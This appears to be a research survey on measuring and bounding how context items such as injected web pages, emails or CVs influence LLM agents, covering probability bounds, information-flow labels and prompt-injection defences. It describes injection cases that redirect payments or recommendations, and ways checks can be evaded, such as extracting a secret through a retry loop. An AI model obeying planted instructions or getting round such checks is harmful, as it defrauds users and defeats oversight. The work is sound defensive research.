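Similar wording does not settle this, and we also need to know how often the agent would have written the note without the post. The bounds on the probability of necessity apply to the note just as they do to an action. With the original probabilities, if the agent read the post and wrote the note, the chance that it would not have written the note without the post is at least 1 − 0.1/0.8, or 87.5%, under any coupling. If the agent wrote the note with probability 0.7 even without the post, that chance would be between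 12.5% and 37.5%, so the agent would have written most such notes without the post.

The post might also have prompted the agent to check the developer's website, which confirmed the fault. The agent would then have independent evidence, but it might never have looked for it without the post. The total effect includes this as part of the post's influence, and I think it should, since the agent would have kept the plug-in more often without the post. But a company that wants to know whether its agent trusts anonymous forum users has less reason to worry than if the agent had just copied the claim.

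An auditor can separate copying from checking by changing a detail in the post, as with the account numbers in the payment example, and running the agent forward several times. Suppose the post names version 4.2 of the plug-in and the auditor changes it to 4.3. If the agent now usually writes 4.3 in its notes, it is taking the detail from the post. If it still writes 4.2, it is getting the detail from somewhere else, although the post may still have prompted it to look.

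## Influence that leaves the next action unchanged

The forum post affected a decision the agent actually made. An item can also change how an agent would respond to something that may never happen.

Suppose an office agent planning a staff trip reads a travel newsletter that also praises a furniture supplier called Alder. The agent's next step is to look up train times, and it would make the same search without the newsletter, so comparing next actions gives an influence of zero. But if someone later asks it to order desks from either Alder or a competitor, it picks Alder with probability, say, 0.8 if it has read the newsletter and 0.5 if it hasn't. The newsletter has dispositional influence, meaning that it changes what the agent is disposed to do without changing what it does now.

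The change can sit in four places.

| Where the change sits | Example | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of unchosen actions | The review page doubles the chance of booking courier B, but the agent books A | Deleting the page |
| Activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text | The activations for a later sentence carry traces of the newsletter | Deleting the newsletter and recomputing the activations |
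| Text in the context or in stored memory | The agent saves a note that Alder is reliable | Deleting the newsletter and the note |
| Files or records outside the model | The agent saves the newsletter to a shared folder | Restoring the folder |

The text in the context normally determines the probabilities and activations, so restoring the text restores their old values. But stored notes and files can outlast the session, and a different agent may read them. A file can change even when the action doesn't, because the command "save this page" is the same whatever the page contains.

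### When two histories leave an agent in the same state

Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, treat two histories as leaving a system in the same condition if both give the same probability distribution over everything that could follow. Each group of equivalent histories is a causal state, although they use "causal" in a very weak sense and the definition concerns only prediction.

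An agent also receives inputs, so we need the version that Barnett and Crutchfield (2014) developed in *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes*. Let h and h′ be two histories of what the agent has read and done, x a sequence of later inputs, and y a sequence of later actions. The histories are equivalent if

P(y | x, h) = P(y | x, h′) for every x and every y

An item has no influence on the agent's state if the history with the item is equivalent to the baseline history. To apply this definition, we have to choose the baseline, decide which outputs count as the same action, and decide where the agent ends. The last choice matters because the definition compares the two histories under identical later inputs. If we count a file's contents as an input, we would miss a change to the file, so to detect it we have to treat the files as part of the agent.

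Comparing only the next action is the crudest version of this test. Shalizi and Crutchfield describe first grouping histories that give the same distribution for the next event, then splitting those groups by the distribution over the next two events, then the next three, and so on. The histories with and without the newsletter start in the same group and separate only when the sequence is long enough to include a request for desks.

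Shalizi and Crutchfield prove that if two histories are fully equivalent and the same event follows both, the longer histories are equivalent too. If two histories only give the same probabilities for the next action, those probabilities may differ once the same event has followed both.

Another formulation describes a system's state entirely through tests. In *Predictive State Representations*, Singh, James and Rudary (2012) define a test as a sequence of inputs and a sequence of outputs, and its result as the probability of getting those outputs from those inputs. They imagine an infinite table with a row for every history and a column for every test. Two histories are equivalent when their rows are identical. *Closing the Learning-Planning Loop with Predictive State Representations* (2009) explains that someone who knew the expected results of all possible tests would know everything about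 the system's state.

### Why finite testing is not enough

A single reliable difference between two rows shows that an item had an influence, but an auditor would have to check every column to show that it had none.

Suppose the auditor runs the travel agent through 1,000 ordinary continuations, and furniture comes up in one in a thousand on average. There is a 37% chance that it comes up in none of them. If it does come up, one answer can't distinguish a probability of 0.8 from one of 0.5. The auditor would need about 40 draws in each context to tell them apart with reasonable confidence. Adding a request for desks to the tests would solve this case, but the auditor would have to suspect the influence already. The newsletter might also matter only when the order is urgent, or only after the user has complained about a late delivery. For any finite list of tests, we can describe an agent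 that gives the same results on all of them and differs on one that the list omits.

Finite testing would be enough if we knew a limit on how complicated the agent was. Singh and colleagues show that if the table has rank k, the results of k well-chosen "core tests" determine the results of all the others. The rank is the size of the largest set of columns in which no column is a weighted sum of the others. If a system's behaviour depends only on its last n steps, and each step has I possible inputs and O possible outputs, then k is at most (I · O)ⁿ. With only ten possible inputs, ten possible outputs and a memory of 20 steps, this limit is 10⁴⁰. The actual rank might be far smaller, but the auditor would have to know it and find the right tests. A real agent reads free text, which allows far more than ten inputs, and if it can store notes and files, its behaviour can depend on steps that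 are no longer in its context.

Each test also changes the system under examination. *Inexhaustible uncertainty* describes a theorem by E. F. Moore about simple deterministic machines. Moore showed that there is a machine for which every pair of states can be told apart by some experiment, but no experiment can determine which state the machine started in. An auditor can avoid this problem by restoring the recorded history before each test, if the restoration includes the agent's memory and files.

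Testing can't establish that the newsletter has no remaining influence, but the way a system is built sometimes can. If a program removes the newsletter and everything derived from it, restores the files, and leaves a context identical to the baseline, the agent will have the same policy as in the baseline under every later input. This requires tracking what was derived from the newsletter, which information-flow labels on memory are meant to do.

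### Influence that a planted phrase missed

Lorup (2026), in *Counterfactual Likelihood Tests for Indirect Influence in Private Reasoning Channels*, shows that a behavioural check can easily miss influence. The study used a seven-billion-parameter model as both proposer and verifier. Each role reasoned in private and then made a public statement. In one version of the model, the verifier had access to the proposer's private reasoning, while in the other a mask blocked that access.

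Lorup first planted canaries, which were random strings or absurd claims, in the private reasoning and checked whether the verifier repeated them. It did so in 0% of cases in both versions, including the one where it had full access to them. The second test worked as follows:

1. Take a recorded exchange and replace the proposer's private reasoning with reasoning from a different exchange.
2. Keep the proposer's public statement and the verifier's recorded text exactly as they were.
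3. Measure how much less probable the verifier's text has become, as an average change in log-probability per token.

Lorup also ran the test in the other direction, replacing the verifier's private reasoning and scoring what the proposer wrote next. Across both directions, the scored text became less probable in 54.4% of cases without the mask and 13.6% with it. The figure with the mask combines 25.3% for the verifier's text and 2.0% for the proposer's. The text's natural-log probability fell by an overall average of 0.068 per token without the mask and 0.022 with it. Over a text of 100 tokens, a drop of 0.068 per token divides the probability of the whole text by about 900. The averages are easier to interpret than the percentages, because the percentages count any drop, however small. A replacement with purely random effects could therefore score about 50%.

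Some influence remained despite the mask because the model had computed the public statement's activations while it still had access to the private reasoning. The verifier could use those activations, so the same public words carried different information depending on what had preceded them. In a larger test on three masked versions, replacing the proposer's reasoning lowered the log-probability of the verifier's text by more than 0.05 per token in 24–39% of cases. Influence in the other direction passed that threshold in 2–7% of cases. When Lorup then blocked the link from private reasoning to public activations, the difference was exactly zero in all 13,734 comparisons. Lorup notes that this follows partly from the design, since the replaced text could no longer reach the verifier.

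The test shows that a canary test can detect no influence even when the probabilities have changed. It measures the probability of existing text, so it doesn't show that the verifier would have reached a different conclusion. It also covers only one family of models with an unusual structure.

### Information that is present but doesn't decide the action

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, studied an open-weight model, gpt-oss-20b, in a small maze described in text. The model had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. In one experiment, they interrupted its reasoning, added a sentence, and made it choose one of four moves immediately. When the sentence supported the move the model already favoured, the average probability of that move rose from 0.757 to 0.989. The logged move would typically be the same with or without the added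 sentence.

That kind of shift could matter later, because a supporting sentence may make an agent harder to redirect. When Okcu and colleagues instead added a sentence recommending the second most probable move, the model switched to it in every case where the move it eventually made had a probability below 0.7, but in only 62.5% of cases where that probability was at least 0.95. However, they didn't test the two sentences one after the other.

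The paper's main measure, the belief–action gap, estimates how much value the model loses by choosing its move instead of the best move given what its activations indicate about its situation. The measure uses trained probes, which are classifiers that read information from activations, and values for each situation inferred from the model's own choices. Over 3,194 decisions, the gap fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after it, even though the probes located the model less precisely after reasoning. In three further examples, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and still chose to move into it.

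The size of the gap is uncertain because some of it may come from poor estimates of what the model was trying to achieve. The inferred values predicted only 29.2% of moves in new situations before reasoning and 45.2% after, compared with 25% for guessing among four moves.

Okcu and colleagues also found that information that is easy to read from a model's activations can be hard to use to control the model. At one site, a probe could predict how decided the model was, but pushing the activations in a direction associated with a particular move produced that move 3.6% of the time, the same rate as pushing them in a random direction.

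Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*, found a similar separation in agents that read injected commands. They gave models the same command, such as "Calculate 24 plus 76", either as a request to execute or as part of a note to summarise. They then trained a probe to classify the command as an instruction or as data from the model's activations. On the hardest version of the task, where the formatting cues were reversed between training and testing, the probe scored 0.924 for Qwen-2.5-7B, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A classifier using only surface features such as length and punctuation scored 0.508.

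They then tested at which of the network's successive layers this information could affect the choice of tool. They altered the activations at one layer at a time, along the direction that separates instructions from data. In 100 pairs of prompts, one needing a weather tool and the other a calculator, the alteration never changed the choice at layers 8 to 16 but changed it in 82–98% of cases at layers 18 to 22. The probe could read the distinction at earlier layers than those where the alteration had a strong effect, so "before" in the title refers to depth within one computation, not to earlier steps in a run.

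Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't show how the model decides when nobody alters it. Both prompts in each pair were also genuine requests, so at the later layers the direction may carry information about the required tool as well as the difference between instructions and data.

Given these two studies, activations alone are weak evidence of dispositional influence. A probe may find an injected command in an agent's activations even if the agent ignores the command. But two histories that produce different activations can still be equivalent, if no later input would make the agent act differently after one than after the other.

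### Whether an unused disposition counts

One view is that a disposition the agent never exercises does not influence its behaviour. If nobody asks for desks, the newsletter changed nothing that the travel agent did, and an auditor explaining the trip has no reason to mention it. The strict definition is also far too broad. A user could always ask the agent to quote the newsletter, and the agent would answer differently if it had never read it, so almost any text that an agent can still recall would count as having influenced its state.

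The opposing view is that a safety assessment must count dispositions because it concerns situations that haven't arisen. A smoke alarm with a flat battery behaves like a working one until there is smoke, so an inspector who checked only their past behaviour would approve both.

The disagreement is largely about which later inputs to consider. Suppose furniture comes up in one session in a thousand, whether or not the agent has read the newsletter. The total variation distance between complete sessions with and without the newsletter is then 0.001 · 0.3 = 0.0003. If someone asks for desks, the distance is 0.3. Barnett and Crutchfield define equivalence separately for each input sequence so that it describes the device and not the inputs the device happens to receive. One of their example devices stays in a single state when its input is all ones, and so appears to have no memory, but it divides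 its time equally between two states when coin tosses supply the input.

An explanation of a finished run need only consider the inputs that actually occurred, so it can leave out a preference for Alder that was never used. That preference should count when deciding whether to keep using the agent, especially if an outsider could both plant text and affect what the agent reads later. In that case, the ordinary frequency of furniture orders would be a poor guide to the risk. But "no influence under any later input" is too strict a standard for an assessor to apply. A workable standard specifies which later inputs to consider and which actions matter, such as purchases and disclosures but not quotations. The newsletter fails this standard if the inputs include a request for desks, while one that affects only what the agent can quote passes.

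## Bounding how far an item can shift behaviour

Once we have specified which later inputs and actions matter, we can compare the agent's behaviour as a whole with and without an item. Let P be the probability distribution over complete trajectories when the item is in the context, and Q the distribution when the agent starts from the baseline context instead. If the total variation distance between them is at most D, then for any event S, such as "the agent pays an account that is not on the supplier list",

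P(S) ≤ Q(S) + D

We can calculate P and Q separately, so this comparison needs no coupling. However, we can't use it to determine whether the item affected a particular run. If an action had a probability of 0.01 and D is 0.01, the item may account for every occurrence of the action or for none. We still have to choose a baseline context, because Q depends on it. We also have to choose an outcome partition, because the distance between complete transcripts can be close to 1 even when the agent makes exactly the same payments in both cases.

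A company deciding whether its agent should read suppliers' emails can use such a bound directly. Such a bound is hard to get because nobody can list all the trajectories of a 50-step run. It is easier to bound the difference at each step and work out how the differences accumulate.

### From one step to a whole run

We compare the two policies at a shared history, meaning the same sequence of actions and tool results, with the item in one context and the baseline in the other. We assume that the environment responds the same way to the same history, so only the policy's factors in the probability of a run differ between P and Q.

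This assumption fails if, for example, the agent saves the item to a file and opens the file later. We then have to treat the opened file as a second place where the item enters the run.

**Total variation.** Suppose the two policies are at most d apart at every shared history. As long as the runs have matched so far, we can pair their next draws so that they differ with probability at most d. They then match for all T steps with probability at least (1 − d)ᵀ, which gives

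TV(P, Q) ≤ 1 − (1 − d)ᵀ

The pairing is used only in the proof, and the result holds whichever coupling we assume. For d = 0.01 and 50 steps, the bound is 39.5%. We can't tighten it without more information, because some cases reach it. If the item adds a 1% chance at each step of an action the agent would otherwise never take, the agent takes that action at least once in 39.5% of runs.

**KL divergence.** The environment's factors cancel in the ratio of P(run) to Q(run), so the logarithm of the ratio is a sum of one term per step. Averaging over runs that contain the item gives

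KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ over steps of the average of KL(π with the item ‖ π with the baseline)

KL divergence can give a much tighter bound when the item causes small changes at many steps. Suppose the agent chooses between two equally good search terms at each step, and the item raises the probability of the first from 0.50 to 0.51. Over 50 steps, the total variation rule gives an upper bound of 39.5% on the whole-run distance. The KL divergence is 0.0002 per step, or 0.01 in total, so Pinsker's inequality lowers that bound to 7.1%. The actual distance is about 5.6%.

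If no output at any step is more than e^ε times as probable in one context as in the other, then no run of T steps is more than e^(εT) times as probable, because the likelihood ratios multiply across steps. With ε = 0.1, the probability of an output can change by about 10% at each step, but the probability of a 50-step run can change by a factor of about 148.

| Steps | Total variation, from 0.01 per step | Total variation, from a KL divergence of 0.0002 per step | Likelihood ratio, from e^0.1 per step |
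|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 3.2% | 2.7 |
| 50 | 39.5% | 7.1% | 148 |
| 200 | 86.6% | 14.1% | 485 million |

Researchers worked out these rules in detail for differential privacy, a standard that limits how much one person's record can change an algorithm's output. An algorithm is (ε, δ)-differentially private if P(S) ≤ e^ε · Q(S) + δ for every event S, where P and Q are its output distributions on any two databases that differ in one record. *Composition Theorems for Multiple Differential Privacy Constraints* (2026) notes that a limit on total variation distance is the special case ε = 0. *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (2022) also gives the expression 1 − (1 − δ)ᵏ, as the probability that k uses of a worst-case algorithm produce an output possible with only one of the two databases.

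These results apply to agents because they cover adaptive composition. *Advances in Differential Privacy and Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2024) describes a version in which an adversary chooses each query after seeing the earlier answers, while the choice between the two databases stays fixed. Similarly, an agent's later contexts depend on its earlier draws, while the item's presence or absence is fixed from the start.

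Simply adding up the values of ε is the best we can do if we insist on a pure ratio bound, according to *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (2013). If we allow a small additive term δ′, the total for k steps falls to

ε′ = ε · √(2k · ln(1/δ′)) + kε(e^ε − 1)

With ε = 0.1, 50 steps and δ′ of one in a million, this reduces the factor from 148 to about 70.

In practice, the policies with and without the item have to be close in everything that stays in the context, including the agent's wording. Suppose an item changes only the wording of a note, and the agent's next tool call depends only on that note. At every shared history, the tool call is the same with or without the item, so a per-step comparison of tool calls gives zero. Yet the two complete runs may end in different tool calls every time, because the notes differ. We can safely group outputs into actions after combining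 the steps, but grouping them beforehand can hide this influence.

The other problem is that nobody can test every shared history, so a figure such as d = 0.01 is an assumption unless some part of the system enforces it. The KL rule needs only an average over runs with the item. Similarly, the total variation distance between whole runs is at most the sum of the average distances at each step. An auditor can estimate these averages by sampling but can't guarantee them that way.

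### What a bound promises about a rare action

A small distance can still allow a serious increase in the probability of a rare harmful action. Suppose an agent could send a customer list to an outsider. For each bound, the table gives the highest probability the bound allows for the agent sending the list when the item is in the context.

| Bound on the whole run | Never happens without the item | One in a million without it | 0.1 without it |
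|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation at most 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001001 | 0.101 |
| KL(P ‖ Q) at most 0.001 | 0 | 0.000226 | 0.114 |
| Likelihood ratio at most 148 | 0 | 0.000148 | 0.994 |

A total variation distance of 0.001 may come entirely from a change in the probability of the harmful action. The item could then raise the probability of a leak from one in a million to about one in a thousand, while barely changing anything else the agent does. An agent that handles 100,000 requests a day would then leak about 100 times a day instead of once every ten days.

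A likelihood-ratio bound protects better against events that were already extremely rare, but it barely constrains common ones. It can also be impossible to satisfy, because top-k or top-p sampling may keep a token in one context and drop it in the other, which makes the ratio infinite. KL divergence has the same problem in one direction.

The choice of measure depends on the harm. Total variation is suitable for an action that is tolerable at a rate of one in a thousand. For an action that should practically never happen, we need a ratio bound and good evidence that the action is rare in the baseline. We need that evidence because an agent that leaks the list in 10% of runs without the item can still satisfy any of these bounds.

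### Copyright and private prompts

Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, used a bound of this kind for copyright. Their item is a copyrighted work in the training data, and their baseline is a "safe" model trained without it. A model p is k-near access-free on a prompt x if, for every protected work C,

Δ(p(· | x) ‖ safe_C(· | x)) ≤ k

where Δ is a chosen measure of divergence. If Δ is the largest log-ratio, no output is more than e^k times as probable as under the safe model (using natural logarithms). A model that has never seen a novel is extremely unlikely to produce a page of it word for word, so for moderate k the protected model is too. One way to build such a model is to train two models on separate parts of the data and combine them. If each work is in only one part, at least one of the two models has never had access to it.

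The main criticism is that a model can meet this definition and still let users copy protected works verbatim, as *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) proves. The definition's guarantee covers only a single prompt that is independent of the training data. It does not cover many prompts, or even one prompt based on ideas in the work that copyright does not protect. Both gaps matter for agents because an agent's run consists of many prompts, each containing text that earlier steps produced. Even with a small limit per step, an agent may still copy a passage one piece at a time.

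Differential privacy for prompts limits the influence of the context instead of the training data. *DP-Fusion* (Thareja, Nakov and colleagues, 2025) labels the sensitive tokens, runs the model with and without them, and blends the two output distributions so that the result stays within a bounded distance of the distribution without those tokens. At ε = 0 the sensitive tokens have no effect, and higher values allow more influence and better text.

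Blending the courier agent's policies with and without the review page in equal parts gives probabilities of 0.4 for courier A, 0.3 for courier B and 0.3 for asking the user. This halves the total variation distance from the baseline, from 0.2 to 0.1, and the page makes booking B 1.5 times as likely instead of twice as likely. The program enforces this limit whatever the page contains, which measuring past runs could not do.

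Such methods are usually criticised for making outputs less useful, and Thareja and colleagues themselves criticise earlier ones for a poor trade-off between privacy and quality. Long outputs make the trade-off worse because the per-token bounds multiply. If each token's probability may change by a factor of at most e^0.01, or about 1%, a text of 500 tokens may be up to 148 times as probable as in the baseline. The guarantee also covers only labelled tokens, and a person who doesn't know which email is malicious can't label it.

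*Estimating Privacy Leakage of Augmented Contextual Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) uses similar arithmetic to measure influence instead of limiting it. Its context influence score is the sum of the absolute changes in each generated token's log-probability when a short piece of text is removed. This resembles a leave-one-out score, except that increases and decreases can't cancel. The context influence score describes one context and one response, so it gives a lower estimate of the possible leakage, whereas a differential privacy guarantee has to cover every response.

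### Zero influence

If we require the distance to be zero for everything a given observer can see, we get probabilistic noninterference, a standard property in computer security. Two inputs that look the same to the observer must produce the same distribution of visible outputs. To protect an agent's actions from an untrusted web page, we define the observer as someone who sees only trusted data. Inputs that differ only in the page then look the same, so anything the agent does with trusted data must have the same probability whatever the page contains.

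Information-flow control enforces this with labels. A program marks the page as untrusted, marks everything computed from it as untrusted too, and stops the agent from using untrusted values where it shouldn't. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, built a small programming language for agents, the LLMbda calculus, in which they could prove that such labels work. Its main rules are:

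1. When a program sends a value to the model, the whole conversation takes on that value's label.
2. The model's response takes on the conversation's label. If the program runs the response as code, so does everything the code computes.
3. A program can fork a conversation, have the model read untrusted text in the fork, and then discard the fork. The main conversation keeps its old label, but any value that comes back from the fork is still marked as untrusted.
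4. A tool can check the labels of its arguments, and the run stops if they break its policy.

The rules don't depend on how the network uses the text. They treat every response as if it depended on everything in the conversation.

Labels also have to account for steps that a program skips. Garby and colleagues found such a leak in CaMeL, an earlier defence that runs code written by a model and tracks where data came from. In their example, a program sets a flag to false only if a customer's balance is below some threshold. When the balance is high, the program skips that instruction, so CaMeL never marks the flag as secret. The flag still reveals that the balance is high, and a later instruction can send an email that depends on the flag.

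Their main theorem covers every program in the language and every observer. Its one exception is that hidden data may affect whether a run finishes. A run that breaks a policy stops, so the probabilities in each output distribution may add up to less than 1. The theorem guarantees that the two distributions are compatible, meaning that some distribution with a total of at most 1 gives every output at least as much probability as either of them does.

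For example, suppose the observer sees "approve" with probability 0.5 and "refuse" with probability 0.3 when the page is present, and each with probability 0.4 when it is absent. In both cases, the run never finishes with probability 0.2. The larger probabilities for each output, 0.5 and 0.4, sum to 0.9, which does not exceed 1, so the distributions are compatible. A further result limits the distance between the distributions of visible outputs to the average probability of not finishing. Here the limit is 0.2 and the actual distance is 0.1. If both programs always finish, the distributions must be identical.

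To prove the theorem, Garby and colleagues define a version of the program that skips any computation as soon as its label rises above what the observer can see. This version behaves the same with or without the page, and it finishes at least as often as the original. Its output distribution therefore lies above both of the original program's distributions, with and without the page.

The guarantee requires correctly labelled inputs and tracked values throughout. It also assumes that each response is drawn from a distribution that depends only on the conversation. The theorem does not protect against a malicious page that someone has labelled as trusted. The exception for unfinished runs can become serious if an untracked program keeps restarting the agent. Each attempt reveals whether a policy blocked it, and Garby and colleagues describe how an attacker could use CaMeL's retry loop to extract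 a whole secret one bit at a time.

Strict labels would prevent many ordinary tasks, so the language has an "endorse" instruction that marks an untrusted value as trusted. A second theorem shows that endorsing data never weakens the protection of secrets, though it does weaken the protection of actions, as intended. For example, a program can ask the model to sort an untrusted email into one of n fixed categories and then endorse the category. The email's author can then pass on at most log₂ n bits, but even one bit can completely determine an action. If the categories are "pay" and "don't pay", the email's author can decide whether the payment is made.

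*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses noninterference to define how a system that checks an agent's tool calls would ideally behave. For any two contexts that differ only in a secret, the distributions over what leaves the system should be at most δ apart. The paper calls this "the yardstick we measure against, not a property we claim". Its outcome partition is the ordered list of outgoing messages, kept as raw bytes so that a leak still counts if the agent encodes or paraphrases the secret.

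Li and colleagues prove narrower guarantees about recorded paths and authorised effects, and they state that they have no bound of this form for any δ. They have good reasons for not claiming one. The property covers every possible context, so a finite number of runs can't establish it. They can't conclusively refute it either, because it compares distributions and not individual runs. Anyone who can see when the system refuses a call may also learn something from the refusals.

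### Measuring a small flow

*GIF* (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) argues that noninterference is too strong a target for language models. Any token may slightly affect any later one, so cautious labels soon cover nearly the whole context. *GIF* instead measures the size of the information flow.

Their method, Geometric Information Flow, works on embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the network. It considers a small random change U to the embeddings of one passage, with variance τ, and asks how much the next token Y reveals about that change. The answer is the mutual information I(U; Y), which is zero if the token is independent of the change. For small changes, they prove that

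I(U; Y) ≤ ½ · log det(I + τM) + o(τ)

The I on the right is the identity matrix, and the matrix M describes how strongly a change in each direction would move the distribution over next tokens. The term o(τ) becomes negligible as τ approaches zero. Calculating M takes a lot of compute, so the bound uses an estimate of the sum of its diagonal entries instead, which makes it slightly looser.

In one example, a job applicant hides an instruction in a CV, and an agent then recommends the applicant at a salary of $200,000. The method attributes 82 bits of flow to the instruction, 27 to the company's hiring criteria and 16 to the remaining text.

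The guarantee covers only tiny changes around the text that the model actually read, and deleting a passage is a large change. The score also shrinks towards zero as the model becomes certain of its next token, since M depends on how spread out the token probabilities are. If an injected command makes the model 99.99% sure of the attacker's account number, a slight change to the command barely affects that prediction, so the command's score is low, even though deleting it could change the payment completely. The method also keeps the rest of the text fixed, so, like teacher-forced replay, it leaves out influence that passed through the agent's earlier notes.

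Štorek and colleagues avoid part of this problem by using the scores only to rank passages. The model's certainty lowers the scores of all passages for a given token, so the ranking may still be useful. They tested on three benchmarks how well the highest-ranked tokens distinguished runs in which an attack or leak succeeded from other runs. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the method averaged 0.80 to 0.91, depending on how many tokens they considered. They also asked GPT-5.5 to pick out the influential tokens. It averaged 0.73 to 0.87 and cost about nine times as much.

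Computing the scores with a model of only 0.6 billion parameters, instead of the one that had acted, changed detection results by less than one percentage point. This makes the method practical for models whose internals are private, although the proof then applies to the small model and not to the agent. These experiments support using the method to find suspicious text, but they don't test whether the bound limits what an attacker can achieve.

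### The cost of a low bound

Labels are reliable because they mark everything an item may have influenced, including values it didn't actually change. This broad marking also leads the agent to complete fewer ordinary tasks, as tests of *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) show. In this system, the model writes a complete plan before any tool runs, and a program then traces labels through the plan. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks with prompt-injection attacks, label checks reduced successful attacks to zero, but they also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 53.0% to 29.0%. On a version with several requests in a row, that share fell from 62.5% to 35.3%.

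Girrens and Wang attribute most of the loss to the checks rejecting plans that use outside data in sensitive actions. Many legitimate tasks require such plans. For example, if a user asks the agent to pay the invoice that arrived yesterday, the account number has to come from the invoice.

Labels can also stay attached to an item when it is stored in memory, which would deal with the travel newsletter that changed a later furniture order. SPA stores earlier results with their labels and shows the planning model only a description of each one. When a needed result was available, later requests retrieved it 89.9% of the time with label checks and 95.4% without them. Most of the lost performance therefore seems to come from restricting what the agent may do with outside data, and comparatively little from hiding stored text from the planner.

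Garby and colleagues also found that CaMeL completed fewer tasks with its policy checks on. On AgentDojo's banking tasks with GPT-5.2, it completed 66.7% without the checks and 37.5% with them. Their own agent completed 75% with its checks on, and across three models it resisted attacks in all but two of 1,296 attacked runs. However, the code that agent wrote could mark untrusted data as trusted. When they removed this option for two of the models, completion fell from 75% to 62.5% for one and from 64.6% to 54.2% for the other. The completion rates come from 16 tasks repeated three times, with margins of error of around 20 percentage points, so the size of these differences is uncertain.

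No technique can remove this conflict entirely, because useful items have to shift behaviour. If two genuine invoices have different account numbers, a good agent pays a different account in each case, so the total variation distance between its two payment distributions is close to 1. An agent with a bound of 0.01 would hardly use its invoices.

The company can instead apply the bound to a coarser partition of outcomes, such as "pays an account on the supplier list", "pays any other account" and "pays nobody". The two invoices may then give a distance near zero, while a fraudulent invoice that makes the agent pay an unknown account gives a large one. For this, the company has to decide which influence is legitimate and have a reliable supplier list. The coarser partition would also miss an invoice that redirects a payment from one approved supplier to another.

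Another option is to bound the harm and leave influence unlimited. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta et al., 2026) computes an upper limit on the probability that a run breaks a policy, without assuming that failures are independent. In one of its examples, a classifier gives two messages probabilities of 0.45 and 0.25 of containing confidential information. A monitor that blocks anything above 0.5 would pass each message separately. But the probability that at least one is confidential could be as high as 0.70, so a monitor that considers them together would block an action that uses both.

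This approach does not penalise an agent for making good use of an invoice. But it relies on the paper's assumption that the error rates of classifiers and other tools are known and that attackers can't affect them. That may well be false for a web page written to deceive the classifier.

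## What a check before each action can certify

A runtime gate has to evaluate a proposed action before the action has any consequences. But it can rerun the model on altered contexts, as long as nobody carries out the actions proposed in those reruns.

Several recent defences against prompt injection use this approach. In prompt injection, someone hides instructions for the agent in material it reads, such as an email or a web page. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reruns each decision with the tool results reworded to sound less like instructions. *CausalArmor* (Kim, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a tool result contributed more to the proposed action than the user's request did. *AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) runs each decision under four versions of the context and tracks the results from step to step.

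The table shows how the designers of each defence settled the open choices.

| Choice | AttriGuard | CausalArmor | AgentSentry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline context | All tool results reworded | User's request deleted, then each tool result deleted in turn | Instructions cut from the newest material, with the user's request kept or replaced |
| Same action | Same tool, with arguments that match or that a model accepts | Exactly the same tokens | Same tool and same arguments after standardisation |
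| One draw or a distribution | One new output | Probabilities from a smaller model | One new output for each version |
| Agent's earlier steps | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Response to an alarm | Empty result and a warning | Flagged text rewritten, later reasoning hidden, new action generated | Instructions removed, new action generated |

### A baseline that doesn't depend on the action

An agent that summarises emails needs the emails, so deleting them would change nearly everything it does. He and colleagues therefore want a baseline in which outside material still provides facts but no longer steers the agent. If p(c) is the probability that the agent proposes tool call c in the real context, and p₀(c) is its probability in that baseline, then the control effect is

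CE(c) = log p(c) − log p₀(c)

The control effect is the leave-one-out subtraction with a different baseline. In the packing-box example, the approval request had a probability of 0.90 with Harlow's full email and 0.70 with the deadline warning removed. If the warning is the only text that steers the agent, the control effect is log(0.90/0.70), or about 0.25.

The natural way to build such a baseline is to look at the proposed call, find the phrases that made it likely, and remove them. He and colleagues point out that this is circular, because to find those phrases we must already know how the material influenced the call, which is what the control effect is supposed to measure. They conclude that the baseline has to be the same for every call the agent might propose. To guide its design, they define control potency, which covers the whole distribution:

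CP = KL(P ‖ P₀)

P is the distribution over sets of tool calls in the real context, and P₀ is the distribution in the baseline. The aim is to weaken whatever lets outside material steer the agent towards any call.

In practice, AttriGuard has a language model rewrite each tool result. The first step turns text that looks like code or a tool call into ordinary sentences. The second turns instructions into third-person statements, so that "You should send the report" becomes a statement that the text recommends sending it. An optional third step weakens claims that an action is necessary. In one test, 12.17% of attacks succeeded with only the first step, and none succeeded with the first two. AttriGuard doesn't calculate either formula, because commercial models usually don't provide the probabilities, and He and colleagues don't claim to have proved that each step lowers control potency.

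CausalArmor avoids the circularity by deleting whole tool results, whatever they say. It checks only privileged actions, such as sending a message or writing a file. For each one, it computes a leave-one-out score for the user's request and for every tool result, and divides by the number of tokens in the proposed action. It flags a tool result S if

score(S) > score(user's request) − τ

With the default τ = 0, this happens when the tool result contributed more than the request. A higher τ flags more text. The scores come from a smaller model standing in for the agent, so they describe that model's policy.

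AgentSentry finds the instructions by replacing the user's request with a fixed question, called a probe, about whether the new material contains an attempt to control the agent. If it does, the model quotes the relevant passages and names the action they call for. The program can then compare four versions of the context, which contain either the request or the probe, with the passages either present or removed, and score each comparison.

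| What changes | What stays the same | Action tested |
|---|---|---|
| Passages removed | User's request | The proposed action |
| Passages removed | Probe | The action named in answer to the probe |
| Request replaced by probe | Original material | The proposed action |
| Request replaced by probe | Cleaned material | The proposed action |

The program raises an alarm immediately if the first two scores are both positive, meaning that each action appears only when the passages are present.

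### Deciding from a single draw

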